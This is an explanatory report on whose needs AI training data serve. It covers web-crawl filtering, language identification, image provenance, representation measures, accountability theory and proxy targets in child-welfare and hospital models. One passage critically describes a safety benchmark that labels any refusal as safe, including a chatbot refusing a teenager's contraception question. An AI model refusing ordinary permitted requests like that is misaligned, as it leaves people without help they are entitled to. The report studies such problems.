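# Who AI Training Data Assumes It Serves, and Why Ethical Principles Do Not Secure Accountability in the Global South

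## The claim that every dataset assumes a user

A training dataset is the text, images, speech or records from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns, along with the labels and ratings people have added. The model picks up patterns from these examples instead of following rules written by programmers, and it tends to do badly on anything the examples lack. Organisations in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build most of the best-known models, but people in Lagos, Dhaka and Lima use them too. Researchers and regulators therefore ask whom a dataset suits, who decided that, and whether anyone is accountable for it.

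Research ICT Africa's *Governance beyond ethics*, a June 2026 article from the Cape Town policy institute, presents the work of its four Just AI Fellows, Elisabeth Achancho, Emmanuel Kpakpo Brown, Shirley Genga and Simbarashe Knox Kaneunyenye. It opens with the claim that every AI model's dataset contains "an assumption about who that technology is meant to serve". For most globally known models, the article says, the assumed user typically comes from the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries. Yet many of these models draw on knowledge and raw data from African societies, including Cameroonian farming practice and Shona medicine.

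### Three claims in one sentence

The Fellows' sentence combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is about whose languages, faces and records appear in the data. The second is about whose needs determined what the model should produce and what its builders counted as a good answer. The third is about who benefits once the system is in use.

An invented case shows that the people who supply a dataset, the people its task is designed for and the people who benefit from it can be different. A software firm in Amsterdam pays farmers in western Kenya for 200,000 photographs of their cassava plants. Its client, a starch factory, wants to know how much cassava it can buy in October, so the firm labels each photograph with the eventual harvest in kilograms. A model trained on those labels doesn't help a farmer with a sick plant. Who gains depends on how the factory uses the forecast.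 It might push prices down in a good year, or it might sign contracts early, which would give the farmers an income they can plan on. A rival firm might train a disease detector wholly on photographs from Thailand. If the disease looks the same in both countries, that detector would help the Kenyan farmer more than the model trained on photographs of her own plants.

Counting African images or Swahili web pages therefore shows only who appears in a dataset, not whom it serves. The Fellows' complaint depends on this distinction, because they say that African knowledge is in the models but that the models serve other people.

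### What "assumption" means here

A dataset has no beliefs, so "assumption" here means what must be true of the people a system is used on for a choice about its data to serve them well. If a developer keeps only English web pages, for example, the dataset assumes that users can ask their questions in English, because the choice serves people who can.

A dataset's builders can assume a particular user without meaning to. Similarly, a web form that requires a first name and a surname fails the many Indonesians who have only one name, whether or not its designer ever thought about Indonesia. The assumed user is distinct from the intended beneficiary, who is the person or group whose needs the builders set out to meet, whether they say so or their choices imply it. A dataset made for Kenyan farmers can still be built on the assumption that they own smartphones.

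The Fellows take little risk in saying that every dataset assumes a user by this definition, since any finite collection fits some people better than others. Their claim about the Global North is the part that could turn out to be false.

Some recent measurements support the claim that every dataset assumes a user. *LUCid* (2026), a study of how AI models adapt to individual users, asked models questions whose right answer depends on where the user lives, without indicating the location. Across all the models, most answers assumed a US or Western setting, although the models could have pointed out the ambiguity or asked. This result describes the models' output and doesn't show which data produced the habit. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) examined the training data, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model reads) and the text that models generate,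 and found that American English had an advantage over British English in all three. The user whom these systems fit best is therefore narrower than "the Global North", since British users are also at a disadvantage.

*Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) had models write metaphors on abstract themes, sometimes for a named culture and sometimes with no culture mentioned, and measured how close in meaning the unmarked metaphors were to the culture-specific ones. On time and death, the unmarked metaphors were significantly closer to the American ones than to those of some other cultures. On success and freedom, a non-US culture was closer in some cases, and the paper concludes that the default does not consistently favour a single worldview. The Fellows' "typically" holds up fairly well for practical questions about places and spelling, but less well across the full range of what a model might write.

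### Where data enter a model

Data enter AI development at several stages, and different organisations may control each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, lists these stages in order for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

Before training, developers and data workers gather examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a standard format. They do much of this with filters, which are rules or classifiers that discard material because of its language, quality or content. In pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad information but no particular task.

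Post-training shapes behaviour with material chosen more deliberately. Developers supply examples of good answers in some domain. They reward the model for outputs that human raters prefer, and for mathematics or code they reward answers that pass a program's checks. Whoever writes and rates the answers also supplies a view of what a helpful answer is. Some of this material now comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and a default in the teacher's answers can pass to the student without the student's developer having chosen it.

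Developers alternate post-training with testing until the results meet their specification. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring models. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, point out that benchmarks set which problems a research community regards as worth solving and how it measures success. If no question on the benchmark is in Yoruba, a model's failure in Yoruba will not delay its release.

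At deployment, the provider (the organisation that builds the system) or a deployer (a bank, hospital or ministry that uses it on or for people) puts the model into use. Developers then continue to collect user feedback and performance figures, fine-tune the model, and connect it to databases of recent facts. They get little feedback from people who tried the system in their own language and gave up.

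Simpler systems skip most of this. A model that scores loan applicants may learn from a single table of past loans. Much then depends on the prediction target, the recorded outcome its builders chose for it to predict.

### The objection from availability

An engineer might answer that no one assumed anything, because the team used the data that existed and more of it was in English. The engineer would be right about the data. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a study of the work users do to make AI usable, notes that the available collections reflect who publishes online and in which languages, and fall far short of the full range of human knowledge.

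The shortage also limits curators who want balanced datasets. In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had each built at least one dataset with fairness as a goal. One found "lots and lots" of online images from India, Japan and the United States but had trouble finding any from African and Middle Eastern countries. Another wanted to include more languages but covered only Spanish and Arabic because the training data for the others were missing. A third pointed out that commissioning new pictures from underrepresented places might require handing out smartphones first.

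The scarcity a team faced explains how its dataset came to fit some people and not others, but it does not improve the fit, which is all the definition concerns. Scarcity matters in deciding whether to blame anyone, where it helps to ask what else the team could have done.

Dataset creators could often have chosen differently. Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 creators of much-cited datasets, including one who had worked on a collection of videos of people assembling IKEA furniture. He had wanted as many women as men, but time and money ran short, and the team kept the mostly male footage it had already paid for. The makers of C4, a cleaned-up portion of the web that Google researchers used to train the language model T5, wanted to remove pornography. They applied a public list of "bad words" unchanged, so the filter reflected the beliefs of whoever had written the list. One of them said that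 editing it would have meant "putting our own beliefs" into the choice.

Zhao and colleagues' interviewees described similar choices about how coarse to make the categories, whether to filter out non-standard English, and whom to hire as labellers. One reported getting much better labels for pictures of buildings when the labeller came from the culture that had built them. A company with little data on a country can also say so, or wait before selling there. The objection holds where no affordable effort would have produced the data. In the other cases, the shortage was partly the result of someone's decision about how much to spend.

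It is hard to say how often that was true of the largest commercial systems. Most of Orr and Crawford's interviewees worked at universities and non-profits, and company employees were generally reluctant to talk. According to *Alignment Debt*, the makers of recent proprietary models have also stopped disclosing what went into them. Outsiders have to infer the makers' choices from how the models behave.

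### What "Global South" hides

In that curator's experience, India was one of the three countries with the most pictures to offer, and it belongs to the Global South on any usual definition. The United Nations' trade and development body includes all of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. It also includes most of Asia, leaving out only Japan, South Korea and Israel, and the Pacific islands, but not New Zealand or Australia. Together these places hold over half of the world's people. The American activist Carl Oglesby coined the term "Global South" in 1969 in an essay against the Vietnam War. It caught on in the 1980s, after the German politician Willy Brandt drew a line across the map between rich and poor countries, and has come to sound more polite than "Third World".

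Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, interviewed 20 AI ethics scholars and practitioners about the term "Global South". Many objected that it lumps together places that are very different. One said that China and India have bargaining power that Ghana and Zimbabwe lack. A Black Brazilian interviewee said that the experience of Black Brazilians often has more in common with that of lower castes in India than with that of São Paulo's white elite. Interviewees also said the term implies that these places are backward in AI and its regulation, that people there do not understand technology, and that they are a market for American products. One said that after police facial recognition led to unlawful arrests at a New Year celebration in Copacabana, commentators blamed Brazilians for not knowing how to use the technology, rather than blaming the technology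 or the policing.

Even so, 18 of the 20 had used the term in their own published material, only two of them in an openly critical way. They attributed this to reviewers and funders. A Latin American researcher said that she has to present work on her own country as informing the Global South, while colleagues in the United States never mention that their work is about the United States. She compared this to web addresses, where plain ".com" means American. The same unstated default that appeared in the chatbots' answers also appears among AI ethics researchers.

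The interviews were all in English and six of the participants worked at US institutions, so the study describes the English-speaking part of the field. It recommends naming particular regions and communities, since a substitute such as "Majority World" would probably carry the same stereotypes. Being specific is courteous, and it also has practical value for datasets, because a collection that suits an English-speaking lawyer in Nairobi may fail a Somali-speaking trader nearby. "Global South" is still useful shorthand for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, as long as writers don't generalize a finding about Hausa to all of these regions.

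### What accountability requires

Whether anyone must answer for a poor fit is a separate question, and people use the word "accountability" loosely. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gave it a narrow meaning that others can check against the facts. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office or professional tribunal. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was less sure about counting interest groups and the general public as forums, since they often have no power to judge or sanction.

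Bovens's definition of accountability excludes publishing information, because no particular body has to scrutinise it, and consultation, because it comes before the decision and nobody has to justify anything afterwards. Both are often treated as accountability. Bovens required that consequences be possible, but did not require formal penalties, since an ombudsman with no power to punish can still secure redress.

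He was writing about public authorities in the European Union, which are by default accountable to someone. A private company that assembles a dataset may have no such duty until a law, a contract or a funder's condition creates one. Accountability also requires a standard for judging conduct. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who included in accountability establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, and applying standards. Accountability for a data choice therefore requires six things: an identifiable decision, a decider, a standard, information, a forum and a consequence.

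C4's word list met some of these conditions. The decision to use it is identifiable because one of the creators described it. Information is also available, since Google's lawyers let the team publish instructions for rebuilding the dataset, though not the dataset itself. It is harder to identify who made the decision, because nine people worked on T5 and one recalled that "none of us was the dataset person". The standard they applied was performance on benchmarks, and the creator reasoned that a crude filter probably did the model no harm because most benchmarks do not mention sex. The forum was an interview with two researchers, in which the creators were free to decline questions and faced no consequences.

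Bovens called the difficulty of finding who made a decision the problem of many hands. The dataset creators Orr and Crawford spoke to passed responsibility up to their legal departments and down to whoever downloaded the data. One of Bovens's remedies is to hold the organisation answerable as a whole, so that a court doesn't have to work out which engineer did what. That works less well for datasets, because they pass between organisations. C4 began as web pages that Common Crawl, a non-profit, had copied. Google's team filtered them, and other developers trained models on the result.

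The Fellows want the law to require traceability, so that people can find the cause of a harm and the party liable for it. Their policy brief, *The foundations of justice-centred AI governance* (Achancho, Brown and colleagues), adds that frameworks confined to ethics, fairness or transparency often leave out questions of power and institutional accountability. Traceability would supply information and might identify who made the decision, but someone else would have to supply the standard, the forum and the consequence.

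## How collecting and filtering web data decides who is represented

Filtering pages with a word list, as C4 did, is one step in a longer pipeline that also sorts pages by language and sets how much text in each language a model is trained on. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) documents every step of such a pipeline, with the code and the tests behind each choice. Its dataset, also called FineWeb2, holds five billion documents in more than 1,000 languages.

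The team judged each step by training two identical small models, one on data that had gone through the step and one on data that had not, and comparing their test scores. They did this in nine languages, including Hindi, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, and later checked the finished pipeline on five more. "Better data" therefore means data that raised scores in the first nine languages, and the team extrapolated the rules for all other languages from those nine.

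### Crawling

Penedo and colleagues started with 96 Common Crawl snapshots of the web, the latest from April 2024. They removed sites on a blocklist of adult pages and extracted the text from the rest. About 40% of the documents then passed a test for English. The world's roughly 7,000 other languages made up the remaining 60%.

A web crawl serves people well if what they write and read is on public web pages. This is largely true of a Dutch civil servant, but much less true of a Wolof speaker in Dakar who sends her family voice messages and reads the news in French. She leaves no Wolof text for a crawl to collect, so her Wolof is missing before any filtering begins.

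Website owners have some control over whether their pages are collected, because they can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. *CommonLID* (2026), a test set for language identification built with speakers of many languages, drew its text from Common Crawl partly because that crawler has always respected robots.txt. People who are described on a page or who commented on it cannot use this file to opt out.

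### Sorting by language

A language identifier is a small classifier that reads the letter sequences in a document and returns a language and a confidence score. It can return only the languages on its list, so text in any other language is discarded or mislabeled. One common tool lists 176 languages. Penedo and colleagues switched to GlotLID, which lists 1,880, and accepted slightly worse results in their lower-resource test languages for the wider coverage.

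FineWeb2 also needs a minimum confidence score for its language identifier, below which it discards a document. An earlier collection, mC4, used a cut-off of 0.7 for every language, which discards more text in languages with close relatives because a classifier is seldom confident about them. FineWeb2 sets each language's cut-off at one standard deviation below its median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. For Swahili, the best cut-off was about 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the documents labelled as Swahili. Models trained on the remainder did better, so removing text can benefit the people who speak a language. Much of the discarded text was presumably noise, or not Swahili at all.

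Small error rates in language identification do great damage to the data for small languages. If a crawl has a million pages in a large language and 100 in a close relative, an identifier that mislabels one in a thousand of the large language's pages as the smaller one adds 1,000 wrong pages, and 91% of the small language's collection is then in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues found real collections with this much contamination, and contamination above 10% in roughly a third of 1,900 languages. They cleaned these up with lists of words that are common in one language and rare in the others.

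*AFROSCOPE* (Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed, 2026) tested language identifiers on 640 African languages, using a score out of 100 that penalises both missed text and wrong labels. GlotLID scored 95 on a benchmark of 54 African languages and 72 on all 640. Typical confusions are between neighbouring languages, such as Kinyarwanda and Kirundi, or Lamnso and Tikar in Cameroon. The paper's own identifier scored 98 on the 640, though that test came from the same pool of sources as its training data. On a human-rights benchmark in 117 African languages, its lead over GlotLID was much smaller, at 78 to 74. These scores alone don't show how much text a given corpus loses, which also depends on what the crawl contained.

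Religious texts, mostly Bible translations, make up 73% of the African-language sentences used to train GlotLID, a language identifier. It may therefore recognise a language best when the text resembles scripture. It also assigns each document a single language, so no label fits a post in which a Lagos trader mixes Yoruba, Pidgin and English.

A language label can also be too broad. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) presents a 41-billion-token collection of European Portuguese, made because multilingual datasets blur a language's regional variants. In this case the European variety is the smaller one, because Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal.

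### Duplicates and quality rules

The web contains many duplicate documents, and training on fewer of them usually produces a better model. FineWeb2's method splits each document into overlapping five-word sequences and compares compact fingerprints of these. If two documents share a fraction *s* of their sequences, the chance of identifying them as duplicates is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. This is 77% for documents that share three-quarters of their sequences and about 5% for documents that share half. The program keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates.

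A program has to find where words end before it can count five of them, and many Southeast Asian scripts don't separate words with spaces. When a language had no word-splitting tool, the team used one from the most closely related language. Removing duplicates helped in most of the nine test languages, but how much it helped varied widely and had no visible relation to how much text a language had.

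Penedo and colleagues then put some copies back. Documents that had never been copied, and those copied extremely often, failed the later quality rules more often than average, so each of these appears once in the final data. Documents copied a moderate number of times can appear up to ten times. A clinic's advice page that no other site reprinted therefore counts for less than a news story that several sites reprinted, regardless of their value to readers.

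The quality rules discard documents that lack a language's most common words, repeat themselves, or have too few lines ending in punctuation. Thresholds tuned on English fail in other languages, since words are shorter in Chinese and longer in German. The team trained 207 small models to compare ways of adapting the thresholds. Several of the best-performing thresholds were set by measuring each language's Wikipedia or, where there was none, the text used to train GlotLID, so the rules favour writing that resembles an encyclopaedia or a Bible. Some Wikipedias contained so much English that English words appeared on the language's list of common words, and the team had to deal with these separately.

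The adapted rules still worked better than uniform ones. FineWeb2 outperformed earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages, but in some languages it did worse than a dataset designed for that language alone, often by native speakers.

Another kind of quality filter uses a classifier trained to recognise pages that resemble Wikipedia, or pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran both kinds on English pages from Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. They classed these people as Western or post-colonial, with the post-colonial group including minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Depending on the group, the Wikipedia-based filter removed 11% to 17% of mentions and the Reddit-based filter removed 33% to 45%.

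Percentages calculated from their counts show that post-colonial people received 16.1% of the mentions before filtering, 15.9% after the Wikipedia-based filter and 16.5% after the Reddit-based one. The Reddit-based filter discarded about two-fifths of all mentions but hardly changed this share, which the crawl had already set. The study covers only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, so it can't show what happens to the writing of everyone else.

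In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters on American text and found that most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language, the variety that many Black Americans speak. Filters could also disadvantage Nigerian or Indian English, though the study did not test either. One of its examples of hip-hop lyrics in C4 reads like Nigerian Pidgin, so its method for finding African American text may also pick up some West African writing.

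### Filters for offensive content

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked which groups' mentions these filters remove. They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, found sentences that mention a gender or a regional origin, and ran seven systems on them. Four were filters for training data: the sexual-word list used for C4, a list of slurs called Hatebase, and two classifiers, Dolma and HateBERT. The other three were guardrails, which check users' prompts and a chatbot's answers: Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which comes from academic research.

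Central America stood out. The figures below give the percentage of sentences mentioning each region that each system flagged, according to Stranisci and colleagues.

| Region mentioned | Sexual-word list | Hatebase | Dolma | HateBERT | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2 | 3.0 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
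| Caribbean | 70.9 | 3.3 | 27.8 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 39.5 | 56.2 |
| Southern Asia | 43.4 | 1.8 | 45.2 | 0.9 | 25.8 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| Western Asia | 34.6 | 15.8 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 24.7 | 38.7 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

The 99% removal rate for Central Americans clearly applies to a heavily selected set of sentences, not to everything the web says about them. The paper describes the set as sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, but that can't be quite right, because the four filters' rates for some regions add up to less than 100%. When Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the same sexual-word list to all mentions of named people, it removed between 1.6% and 4.2%.

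The regional sample is also fairly small, at 9,975 sentences for seventeen regions. Central America's share must be at least about 400 sentences, since a single flagged sentence in a smaller group would exceed Hatebase's 0.2%. That is enough to rule out a fluke of a few sentences, but a handful of websites repeating similar phrases could still supply most of them.

Shared vocabulary probably explains much of the pattern. Three of the four filters rarely flagged the Central American sentences, and the one that flagged them more often matches only sexual words. The terms it matched most often in the earlier study included "sex", "porn" and "nude". The audit follows the United Nations' regional scheme, which counts Mexico as part of Central America, and pornographic sites commonly sort their material by nationality. Two of the guardrails also showed moderate agreement with the sexual-word list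 across the whole sample. The systems may therefore have flagged pornographic text that happened to name a nationality. Changing "Mexican" to "Swedish" in the same sentences and running the systems again would test this.

Even if vocabulary explains the flags, the list still does harm, because it ignores context and removes a Honduran sex-education page along with the advertising. But the evidence that filtering penalizes poorer regions in general is weak. Llama-Guard flagged Western Asia almost as rarely as Western Europe, and in the earlier study the sexual-word list removed a smaller share of mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same gender. The evidence that filtering penalizes women is stronger, because the pattern appears in both studies. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. In the post-colonial group, it removed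 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men.

For the audit, two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove them. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails had flagged. One sentence that Dolma had flagged explained how to examine a wart. The sample deliberately included many cases where the systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not the filters' error rate on the web as a whole, and two readers can't represent the people mentioned in the sentences. Still, the students agreed with each other 85% of the time, and they would have kept most of the flagged text, which is a poor result for tools meant to catch harmful text.

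It is unclear how much this affects current commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers disclosed less about filtering over time. They found no mention of a filter for harmful text in the reports on Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3.

### What reaches the model

After these steps, FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents. In 70% of the 1,868 combinations, more than half the documents come from websites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. If a model's training text in a language is mainly from the Bible, it will include very little about present-day subjects such as mobile money.

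Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that African languages account for less than 0.5% of FineWeb2's documents, compared with 13.3% for Russian and 7% for French. FineWeb2 excludes English, so the African share would be even lower in a collection that included it. African languages make up 53 of Wikipedia's 341 active languages but had less than 5% of its articles in June 2025. Among African languages, Egyptian Arabic has the largest collection on Wikipedia and Moroccan Arabic has the largest in FineWeb2. Afrikaans is second in both, ahead of Swahili, which has many times more speakers.

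Builders can still correct for this when they decide how often a model trains on each language in the final mixture. A common method raises each language's share to a power below 1 and rescales the results. Kwon and colleagues used a power of 0.3 to balance the training data for their identifier. If one language has 4,000 times as much text as another, a power of 0.3 cuts the ratio to about 12 to 1. A power of 1 would leave the crawl's shares unchanged, which serves people well if they need a language in proportion to its presence on the web. A low power favours speakers of small languages, but the model may then train repeatedly on the same few thousand Bible pages.

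The African share of FineWeb2 describes what was openly available to developers. It does not show what any particular chatbot was trained on, since makers of proprietary models seldom publish the mix of data they use.

### Where the pictures come from

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, and captions often name a place. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used these place names to trace pictures to countries in three widely used English collections: Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions. They chose 20 everyday things, such as houses, kitchens, roads, beaches, cars and wedding dresses, and sampled up to a million captions for each thing from each collection. A language model picked out the place names, looked them up in a geographical database and assigned a country. On 5,000 captions the researchers had labelled by hand, about nine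 in ten of the model's country labels were right, and it found a similar proportion of the places named. A separate classifier removed pictures that did not show the chosen thing.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the samples, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. Twelve of the top 15 countries were the same in all three collections, although Google gathered one collection with its own crawlers and the other two came from Common Crawl.

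These shares are calculated only from captions that name a place, and between 55% and 58% of captions don't name one. Captions for flags usually do, but captions for living rooms hardly ever do. The share of American pictures might be higher or lower among those whose captions name no place.

A country's share correlated strongly with its gross domestic product (GDP), at 0.82 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In Re-LAION, it correlated much more weakly with population (0.26), GDP per person (0.22) and the number of internet users (0.34). One plausible reason for the link with GDP is that people post pictures of hotels, flats and jewellery to sell them.

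Caption language affected regional shares more than anything else the study measured. In Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%, second only to Europe's 40.9%. Developers who train on English captions therefore exclude most South American images before any filter runs, even though those images are in the same public collection. Including Spanish captions would help Brazil less, because people there write in Portuguese. How much Spanish captions shift a mixed dataset depends on how many its builders include.

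Having more pictures of a country in a dataset doesn't guarantee that they show more of it. Norway has more pictures in Re-LAION than Mexico, but they are less varied and mostly show mountains, bridges and scenery. Mexico's captions cover a wider range of subjects and often concern police or migrants. A model trained on varied pictures may also produce less varied ones. Stable Diffusion 1.3, an image generator trained on an earlier version of the same English collection, tended to draw Indian cars as old and battered, although the pictures of Indian cars in its training data showed many kinds. Adding more pictures of India might therefore not have fixed the problem.

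### Share of what?

Whether 3.8% is too little depends on what Africa's share ought to be. One simple measure is the representation ratio, which is a group's share of the data divided by its share of the population. The United Nations estimates that about 1.5 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 18.3%, live in Africa. Africa's ratio for the captions is therefore 3.8 ÷ 18.3, or about 0.21, so it has about a fifth of the pictures it would have if pictures were distributed by population. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together have about 5.5% of the world's people and a ratio of almost 9.

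Dividing by population treats every person as an equally likely user, including people with no phone. A company might prefer to count only internet users, because nobody else can use its product yet. If two in five Africans are online, compared with two in three people worldwide, Africa has 11% of users and the ratio rises to about 0.35. This baseline makes the gap look smaller because it leaves out people whom poor connections keep offline, and it will go out of date as they come online.

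Counting English speakers would suit a dataset of English captions, but it assumes that people will use the system in English, which is true of many Nigerians and few Angolans. The result also depends heavily on how well someone must speak English as a second language to count. Counting economic output gives each dollar, rather than each person, an equal claim on the data, which a firm selling image tools to advertisers might find reasonable. African economies make up roughly 3% of world output at market exchange rates, so by this standard the continent is slightly overrepresented in the pictures.

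Basu and colleagues also compared each country's share of the pictures of roads, cars or beaches with its share of the real ones. They called a country underrepresented if its share of the pictures was less than two-thirds of its share of the real objects. By this test, on average 34% of countries were underrepresented and 32% were overrepresented. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented. But by this standard, a country with few cars should have few pictures of cars, even if its drivers need a model to recognise those cars.

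Population is the natural baseline for a system offered to everyone, and Africa's deficit is large by that measure. Makers of a narrower product can choose another baseline if they say which. The choice matters less for text because the gap is so wide that most baselines would show it. The ratio of African languages' share of FineWeb2 to Africa's share of the world's population is below 0.03. However, this ratio compares languages with people, and many Africans write in English, French or Portuguese, so a Senegalese newspaper written in French counts as French in FineWeb2.

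### Who makes the datasets

An older, much-quoted set of figures measures which countries dataset makers have their headquarters in. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a study by a volunteer group called the Data Provenance Initiative, traced nearly 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024. Organisations in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the content in each category (text, speech and video). North American and European organisations made 93% of the text.

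These numbers show where a dataset's makers are based, not whom the data describe. Recordings of Yoruba speakers in Ibadan count as North American if a university in Montreal makes them, and an American question set counts as African if a start-up in Nairobi translates it into Swahili. The makers' location does matter for accountability, since a Nigerian court or regulator can more easily question an organisation in Lagos than one in Seattle. The text part of the audit covers only post-training datasets, so it does not describe the web crawls that supply most of a model's training text.

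Longpre and colleagues measured concentration among countries with the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to incomes. It is the average difference in contributions across all pairs of countries, divided by twice the average contribution per country. It equals 0 if every country contributes the same amount and approaches 1 if a single country contributes everything. For example, it is 0.72 if four countries contribute 97, 1, 1 and 1 datasets. The audit's figures were 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video.

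None of the three had changed significantly since 2013. The number of countries with at least one dataset rose every year, but the established contributors grew as well. The audit stops in 2024 and leaves out private datasets, which may fill some of the gaps. A single project can also change the totals substantially. Asian organisations had 39% of the speech hours, mostly because of YODAS, a collection taken from YouTube.

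## How labels, ratings and prediction targets set whose judgement counts

To train a model for a task, a dataset needs text or pictures and also answers, such as whether a leaf is diseased, whether a borrower repaid, or which of two replies is better. Engineers call the answers they treat as correct the "ground truth". In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that people construct every ground truth through a series of choices. Someone decides what to observe and which features to record, someone draws up the list of possible labels, and someone applies them.

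In one example, a model sorted Martian terrain into 14 types and was right 74% of the time. The investigators then grouped the same pixels into five broader types, and a new model scored 92%. The second model is better only if nobody planning a rover landing needs the distinctions it lost. Labels for everyday things can also lose distinctions that people need. A food dataset that labels injera, roti and arepas as "bread" might produce a very accurate classifier, but it would be little help to a diabetic in Addis Ababa counting carbohydrates.

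Annotators often have less say over labels than the people who write their instructions. The instructions for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages and cultures, required annotators to label a response as safe whenever the model refused to answer. If a teenager in Manila asks about contraception and the chatbot refuses, the annotator must label the response "safe", even if they think the refusal puts the teenager at risk.

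Besides annotators, right answers come from the records that governments and companies already keep and from the ratings people give to chatbot replies.

### A record that stands in for harm

A ministry with millions of files takes its prediction targets from outcomes in its own records, such as which pupils dropped out or which children went into care, and rarely pays annotators to label the files. These outcomes are usually proxies for something that nobody recorded.

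Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe a national system of this kind, a model that scores children by risk in a Latin American country the paper doesn't name. Their organisation, Eticas, audited the model between 2019 and 2020, but the audit report remains unpublished, so outsiders can't check its figures. The dataset covers 3.9 million children. Its 280 variables describe each child's parents, siblings, household and surroundings, and come from seven official sources, including the census, school and criminal records, and the child protection agency's own files. Every month the model produces priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with a suggested alert for each child in the top 5% of estimated risk.

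The system is meant to find children whose rights are at risk, but no register records which children those are. During development, the developers considered five outcomes to predict and chose entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family. According to the audit, they chose it because the model could predict it best, not because it was the closest to the idea of a rights violation.

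An outcome can be easy to predict simply because the institution that produces it behaves consistently. If an agency mostly investigates families it already knows, a family's history with the agency will predict separations very well. In the audit, children with a relative who had passed through the agency were almost nine times more likely to receive a high-risk prediction. Danger may also run in families, so this doesn't prove that the model reproduced the agency's pattern of investigations. But training a model on separations doesn't enable it to separate the effect of danger from the effect of being watched by the agency.

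The labels in this dataset reflect the judgement of the officials and judges who handled past cases. A badly abused child counts as a negative example if the programme had no free place, a judge decided against separation, or the case never reached the agency. The model then learns to give similar children low scores. The system most needed to find these children, because caseworkers already know about the others.

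Separation has some merit as a target because it is a serious event and normally leaves a clear official record. Hotline calls would catch more hidden cases, but they would also include malicious reports and depend on which neighbours choose to call. The audit recommended telling every user what the score predicts, but did not demand a different target.

Medical systems use stand-ins too. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also audited Robot Laura, which warns staff in Brazilian hospitals that a patient is getting worse. Its training target is death in hospital, so a patient who deteriorated but recovered because a nurse noticed counts as a negative example. The system is deliberately set to over-predict deaths so that it misses fewer patients. It predicted death for 31.2% of the men in the audit's sample, when 17.4% died. That setting also reflects a judgement that an unnecessary bedside check does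 less harm than a missed emergency.

### Working through the numbers

About 3 in every 1,000 children in the child-welfare data were separated from their families. At the threshold for alerts, the model detected 73% of them. The table applies these rates to all 3.9 million children as an illustration, since the alerts run only in pilot municipalities, where the mix of children may differ.

| | Separated | Not separated | Total |
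|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (top 5%) | 8,500 | 186,500 | 195,000 |
| No alert | 3,200 | 3,701,800 | 3,705,000 |
| Total | 11,700 | 3,888,300 | 3,900,000 |

Roughly 4% of the alerts are correct, or one for every 22 false alerts, and the model misses 3,200 children. It is still far better than chance. Picking 5% of children at random would find about 585 of the 11,700, and the model finds nearly 15 times as many.

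The system's reported AUC ("area under the curve") was 0.94. AUC measures ranking: 0.94 is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen separated child higher than a randomly chosen other child. Random guessing would get 0.5. The figure summarises performance across every possible threshold, whereas a childhood office works with one. It can also be mistaken for 94% accuracy, which is a different measure. A model that never raised an alert would classify 99.7% of these children correctly while missing every child who was separated.

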